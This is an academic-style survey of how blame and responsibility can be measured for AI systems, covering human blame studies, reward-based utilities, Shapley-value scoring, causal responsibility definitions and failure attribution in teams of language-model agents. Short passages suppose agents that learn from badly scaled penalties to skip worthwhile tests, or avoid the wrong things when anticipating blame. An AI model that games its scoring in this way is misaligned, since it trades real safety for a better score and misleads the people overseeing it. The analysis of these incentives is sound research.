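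Blame also changes when a human and a machine fail together. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) presented participants with cases in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine had killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. The symmetry property behind the Shapley value requires equal blame if either driver could have prevented the death, but people apparently do not treat the two as interchangeable, even when their errors have the same effect.

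Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, compared how people judge humans and AI systems that make or advise on bail decisions. In two experiments with 200 people each, participants judged humans and AI systems similarly blameworthy and causally responsible for the same task. But they assigned humans more of the forms of responsibility that concern present and future duties. This supports using outcome-based measures to describe blame for past decisions, but not responsibility in general.

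*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants. People blamed designers and users more when they considered an AI system's conduct more harmful, but this had little or no effect on how much they blamed the system. That depended mainly on whether they thought blaming a machine was a suitable response at all. A measure that makes blame proportional to lost value would therefore describe people's attitudes to designers better than their attitudes to machines.

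## Artificial agents: whose utilities count and what the score is for

Many artificial agents learn from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each result the agent brings about. Training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible. The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order, so a modeller can put them into a blame formula without first asking people which gambles they prefer. But the numbers reflect what the designers chose to train for, which may differ from what matters morally.

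The size of a reward or penalty can even be accidental. Suppose a hospital robot carries blood samples along the main corridor, where it has a 0.1 chance of knocking a patient over. It could avoid the risk by taking a service corridor, but the delay would reduce its reward by 4 units. Any penalty above 40 for knocking someone over would train it to take the detour, so penalties of 50 and 500 would produce the same behavior. If the robot then took the main corridor by mistake, its expected reward would be 1 unit lower than on the detour with the first penalty and 46 units lower with the second.

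### Three sources for the utilities

The utilities could come from the system's reward, from the preferences of the people who design or use it, or from a public standard of what is reasonable. Suppose the designers in fact set the penalty at 20, so the robot learns to take the main corridor. A porter could have removed the risk by walking ahead of it, but he stayed at his desk. If we treat the two as a group and divide its expected loss by the Shapley value, their blame depends on whose utilities we use:

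| Source of the utilities | Cost of delay | Cost of porter's time | Cost of a knock-down | Robot's blame | Porter's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's reward | 4 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| The hospital managers | 1 | 4 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| A public standard | 2 | 2 | 100 | 4 | 4 |

The reward function has no entry for the porter's time, so the best plan in the first row has him escort the robot down the main corridor. The managers think his time is too valuable for that and would rather the robot took the detour. By the public standard, either precaution would have cost 2 and removed an expected harm of 10, so the two share the loss of 8 equally. The units differ from row to row, so we can compare the shares but not the amounts.

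The robot did nothing wrong as measured by its own reward. The same is true of any system that training has made optimal given how everyone around it behaves. A score based on reward can therefore detect a failure of training, but not wrongdoing by a system that learned exactly what its designers rewarded.

The managers' preferences have some authority because the hospital decides what the robot is for. But the patients bear the injuries, and they had no say in the figure of 30. A public standard seems the best choice when outsiders are at risk, although someone has to write it and people will disagree about the numbers. The reward is still useful as evidence about the designers. The robot acted optimally by its reward but lost 8 units by the public standard, which suggests that whoever set the penalty at 20 bears some responsibility.

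### What a machine has to lose

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's mitigation factor reduces the blame for people who would have had to give something up to act differently. With the porter at his desk, the robot's choice of corridor raised the probability of an injury by 0.1. If $N = 10$, the robot's score is 0.06 when we count the 4 units of reward it would have lost by taking the detour, 0.08 when we count the public's loss from the delay instead, and 0.1 when we assume that a robot has nothing to lose.

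If lost reward counts as a cost, a manufacturer can lower the robot's score by raising the penalty for delay. This is the same problem as in the example of the man who loves his shoes. The public harm from delay is a more plausible cost because patients are waiting for their results. But that harm falls on other people, so it bears on whether the detour was the better choice, and it is odd to call it a sacrifice by the robot.

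Suppose a robot could have saved Tom only by driving under a falling beam. If the robot has nothing of its own to lose, it scores 1 for Tom's death, whereas Bob, who would have had to die to save him, could score as little as 0.01. That difference seems right. But the robot's owner would have lost an expensive machine and may have programmed it to avoid damage for that reason. If so, the loss might partly excuse the owner for programming it that way, so the mitigation factor belongs in the owner's score.

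### Learning blame from choices

Hammond and Belle infer utilities from what people choose instead of asking a designer to write them down. Their system first learns how likely each combination of circumstances, decisions and outcomes is. It stores these probabilities in a probabilistic sentential decision diagram, a data structure that gives zero probability to any combination that logical rules exclude. In the trolley model, the rules leave only 180 of about 8.4 million combinations, which makes blame scores much faster to compute. Hammond and Belle note a parallel between these rules and duties such as a ban on killing.

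To get from choices to utilities, they assume that people make a decision with a probability proportional to its expected utility:

$$\Pr(d \mid x) \propto \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, x]$$

Here $d$ is the decision and $x$ the circumstances. If 60 per cent of people choose one option and 20 per cent another, the first counts as three times as good. This requires more than cardinal utility, because adding the same amount to every utility would change the ratio. It also confuses how many people prefer an option with how strongly they prefer it. If everybody slightly prefers one treatment to another, nobody chooses the second, and its utility comes out as 0.

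Hammond and Belle tested the method on three data sets:

| Data | Records | What they compared the learned utilities with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated decisions about lung cancer | 100,000 | The order expected from patients' life expectancy | Broad agreement |
| A game about allocating tasks to workers | 7,446 | Players' ratings of their own happiness | No clear linear relation |
| The trolley survey | 360 | How often each character survived | Close agreement |

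In the cancer data, the best outcome had a utility of 1, and outcomes in which the patient died averaged 0.134. Hammond and Belle expected the utilities to have the right order but not necessarily the right sizes, which is a weak test for a blame formula that uses the sizes.

The game is the only data set in which real people reported how good the results were for them. The strategies they chose most often did not clearly make them happier, and the learned utilities were almost the same as the frequencies of the outcomes. Hammond and Belle suggest that players may not have had time to find out which strategies worked, or may have misreported the ones they used. They still find the assumption plausible, but the data do not support it. The close agreement in the trolley survey is also weak evidence. The survival rates follow from the same choices as the utilities, as Hammond and Belle acknowledge,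 and the 360 answers were spread over 30 scenarios, only 12 for each.

The blame scores are hard to check. In the cancer model, relying on a CT scan alone scores 0.013 for a wrong treatment, while relying on a more accurate surgical test scores 0. The ranking is right, but Hammond and Belle say judging whether the scores are correct would take at least an extensive survey of human opinion.

### Responsibility before blame

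Beckers avoids the problem of choosing utilities by defining responsibility and leaving blame for later. He wants a definition that people can apply to AI systems and that the systems can use in their own decisions. It has three conditions:

- Control: the act resulted from the correct operation of the system's program.
- Causation: the act caused the outcome.
- Knowledge: by the system's own probabilities, some other act would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely while making the system less likely to be its cause.

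The second condition separates Beckers's account from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness. If the hospital robot takes the main corridor and hits nobody, it still has a positive score for the risk of injury on their measure, but it is not responsible for any injury on Beckers's definition because none occurred.

Beckers also replaces the definition of causation that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use. In one of his examples, a gang leader orders his gang to join him in shooting someone, and they all fire at once, though any one shot would have killed the victim. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, only the leader caused the death, because nobody would have fired without his decision. Beckers's definition counts every member's shot as a cause. A case in which a controller overloads a power line and instructs other devices to do the same would have this structure.

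Beckers's definition extends the NESS test to chains of causes. Alone, the extended test has the strange result that when one assassin holds fire and another kills the victim, holding fire counts as a cause of the death. This is because holding fire kept the first assassin's bullet from hitting the victim, who was therefore still standing when the second assassin fired. Beckers therefore adds that an act is a cause only if some alternative to it would not have caused the outcome through the same chain or any part of it. The only alternative here is firing, which would have killed the victim through part of that chain, so holding fire no longer counts as a cause.

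Beckers's degree of responsibility depends on what each agent expected of the others. Suppose one assassin fires 95 per cent of the time and another only 10 per cent, both know this, and both now fire and hit. The reliable assassin thought his shot raised the probability of death by 0.9, while the hesitant one thought his raised it by 0.05, so the reliable one is more responsible on this measure. Beckers notes that this matches experiments by Kirfel and Lagnado (2021), in which people held the agent who acted typically more responsible when either act alone was enough to cause the outcome.

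The knowledge condition is harder to apply to a program than to an assassin. If the robot's model of the corridors has no variable for patients on crutches, it may assign the same risk to both routes, and under this condition it is then not responsible for knocking a patient over. With the careless doctor, we could use the beliefs he should have had. But the robot's designers chose what it could represent, so asking what it should have known becomes a question about their choices.

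Later work adds some of what Beckers left out. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) extends Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach and takes into account what each agent could be expected to know. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) separates an act's effect through other agents' later decisions from the rest of its effect, which would help when a doctor acts on a system's bad advice. Neither paper supplies the utilities that an account of blame would need.

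### Failures in teams of language-model agents

Developers build teams of language-model agents, programs that use a language model to choose actions such as searching the web or making a payment. When a team fails, its developers want to know which agent to fix. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 such teams. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later actions to match, would have made the team succeed. If there are several decisive mistakes, they assign all the responsibility to the earliest.

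Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. The best automatic method, which used a language model to read the logs, identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time. The models tested are now old, but *ReplayRCA* (2026) still describes reported accuracy in identifying steps as low. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that language models used this way often confuse symptoms with causes.

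Newer methods rerun parts of the process to see what would have changed, but they do not all test for the same thing. Suppose one agent misreads the date in an email. A second agent, which checks dates against the original three times in ten, does not check this one. A third then buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day, as it would 999 times in 1,000.

Three methods applied to the same facts select different agents as responsible. Zhang and colleagues' definition selects the first agent, because correcting the date would have prevented the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) selects the first step after which every feasible continuation fails, which is the purchase, so the third agent is responsible. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, reruns each step, lets the process continue, and selects the latest step at which a fresh attempt makes a detectable difference. Rerunning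 the purchase almost never helps, but rerunning the check helps three times in ten, so the second agent is responsible.

Shah also uses the Shapley value for failures that require two mistakes. Suppose each of two steps goes wrong three times in ten when rerun. Rerunning the process from the first step lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.09, and rerunning it from the second lowers it to 0.3. These reductions of 0.91 and 0.7 add up to more than the total possible reduction of 0.91. The Shapley value gives each step 0.455, and Shah estimated 0.44 and 0.45 by simulating this case.

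These methods measure causal contribution. Shah lets the user supply any outcome score from 0 to 1, so the same calculation would measure lost value if the score reflected how bad each outcome was. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes rerunning methods in terms of utility, but utility there means how fully the agents completed their goal.

Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, measures lost value directly in dollars. In one example, a payment has gone through but the message confirming it is lost. The agent handling the case closes it, and the customer pays for goods that never arrive. Sharma divides the loss into the part that delivering every message would have avoided, the further part that the best available policy would have avoided, and the remainder. A $300 loss that would have been $100 with every message delivered, and $40 with the best policy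 as well, divides into $200, $60 and $40.

Sharma tested this on 545 simulated failures. Faulty messages were to blame for 365 of them. A method that could vary only the agent's steps blamed the agent for all 365 and charged it with $114,383.40, but correcting the steps the method identified would have recovered nothing. The method could not blame the messages because it had no variable for them, just as a game cannot assign responsibility to the Queen of England if she is not one of its players. Sharma used fixed programs instead of language models, so his dollar figures may not apply to real agents.

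In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) focus on the record of who did what. They point out that responsibility often runs along a chain from a user to an agent, a tool and an outside service. A log may show that one agent queried a database but not that another agent told it to. If the log also omits whether a person approved the query, nobody can determine afterwards whether the agent broke a rule. The other measures depend on a complete record, although the record alone would not show how much anyone is to blame.

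| Work | What it measures | Whether the size of the loss matters |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The earliest mistake whose correction prevents failure | No |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | The step that makes failure inevitable | No |
| Shah | The effect of rerunning a step | Only if the user's outcome score includes it |
| Sharma | Dollars lost through messages and decisions | Yes |
| Nian and colleagues | Whether the record shows who did what | No |

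### What blaming is for

A developer who blames an agent for a failed booking wants to prevent another failure. Smart would have thought this a good reason to blame people too. Klampfer (2014) defends a similar view in *Consequentializing Moral Responsibility*. He holds that someone is responsible for an act if it is appropriate to single them out for praise or blame because the act was right or wrong. He then argues that "appropriate" can mean useful, given how blame is likely to affect the person's future behaviour.

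Klampfer mainly argues against the rival view that blame is justified when a person deserves it. If people deserve blame only for what they freely choose, we have to separate their choices from the effects of talent and upbringing, and he doubts that anyone can do this precisely enough. He also thinks desert becomes indeterminate when several people act together, a situation many responsibility measures are designed to quantify.

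P. F. Strawson made the best-known objection to the instrumental view in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). He argued that the good effects of blame are the wrong sort of basis for it, because resentment is a response to the ill will or indifference others show us. Suppose a donor offers a hospital a million pounds if its staff resent an innocent nurse. The offer gives the staff an excellent reason to act as if they resented her, but it does not make resentment fitting. Klampfer rejects Strawson's objection but quotes a related distinction by Neil Levy, that good reasons for treating someone as responsible do not show that they are responsible.

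A training penalty is not an attitude like resentment, so Strawson's objection does not apply to it. It only changes what the hospital robot will do next, and the only reason to choose one penalty over another is its effects. A score used in training should reward improvement, which Shapley blame does not always do. Triantafyllou and colleagues distinguish their task from the credit assignment used in training, because they want to evaluate agents' contributions fairly and interpretably.

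An agent could also respond to blame without further training. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) proposes that agents anticipate their own responsibility and choose plans that do not expose them or others to blame and sanctions. If the score that measures blame is badly designed, such an agent may avoid the wrong things.

### Too much blame and too little

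Suppose a coding agent can run a test that takes time worth 3 units and prevents an expected loss of 5. The test is worth running, but an agent penalized for only half the loss learns to skip it, because running it avoids a penalty of only 2.5. A second test prevents the same loss but takes time worth 8, so it is not worth running. An agent penalized for twice the loss learns to run it anyway, because doing so avoids a penalty of 10.

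Scores that avoid these errors in a group need not add up to the loss. Suppose either of two agents could run the first test. If neither does, the Shapley value assigns each agent blame of 2.5, and both learn to skip the test. Marginal contribution assigns each agent 5, the full effect of its own choice, so one of them learns to run the test, and the other's blame is then 0. When neither runs it, the blame totals 10, twice the loss.

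The same total would mislead an operator who used it to decide whether to keep the two agents in service. If their work is worth 7, it outweighs the loss of 5, but an operator who compared it with the total blame of 10 would remove them. Marginal contribution also gives no signal when preventing a failure requires two agents, as in the graph experiment.

The Shapley value can also be used to divide credit instead of blame. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses Shapley shares of a system's score as rewards for training individual language-model agents. If the reward for preventing the loss is 5, an agent that runs the test alone receives all of it, because the other agent contributed nothing. The Shapley value then encourages running the test, which it discouraged when we used it to divide blame.

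Blackstone's preference for letting the guilty escape rather than punishing the innocent makes sense on the desert view, since punishing an innocent person wrongs them. The preference has much less force for a training signal. If a penalty wrongs nobody, giving an agent too much or too little blame is bad only because of what the agent learns from it. A designer who always used the lowest plausible score would train agents to take too few precautions.

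### The people behind the system

The instrumental view is a guide to training the robot, but not to dividing blame between the robot and the people who built or deployed it. To divide blame on the same basis, we would have to blame whoever can most effectively prevent the next injury. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) discusses a legal version of this idea, which places liability on the party that could have avoided an accident at the lowest cost. It notes that users often cannot assess or repair a defect in an AI agent.

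For the hospital robot, that party is probably the manufacturer, which could change one penalty and retrain every robot it has sold. But if the manufacturer has gone out of business, the hospital or the porter should be blamed instead on the instrumental view, just as Marta should be spared if she is about to emigrate. The effects of blaming different parties also need not add up to any meaningful total, so they can't be used to calculate each party's share of the blame.

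On the desert view, the first question is whether a robot can deserve blame. If it cannot, its share does not automatically pass to a person, since the designers and the porter may all have taken reasonable care. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes this as a responsibility gap and proposes ways to hold the AI system or an associated party, such as its owner, accountable. That may be sensible policy, but having to pay for an accident does not make an owner deserve blame for it.

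There is also a danger of letting people off too easily. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) builds on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of how computers weaken accountability: many people contribute to a system, they treat its bugs as nobody's fault, they blame the computer, and its owners avoid liability. The opposite error is to put the blame on the nearest human operator, whom Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) studies where mock jurors shift fault when they can no longer assign it to the AI system.

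The Shapley value does not settle the division either, because someone has to decide who counts as a separate agent. By the public standard, the robot and the porter each had 4 units of blame. Suppose the manufacturer could also have prevented the whole loss, by setting a higher penalty so that the robot took the detour. The porter's blame is still 4 if we count the robot and its manufacturer as one party, but if we count them as two, each of the three parties gets 2.67. The porter's blame falls by a third, although he did the same thing and could have prevented just as much.
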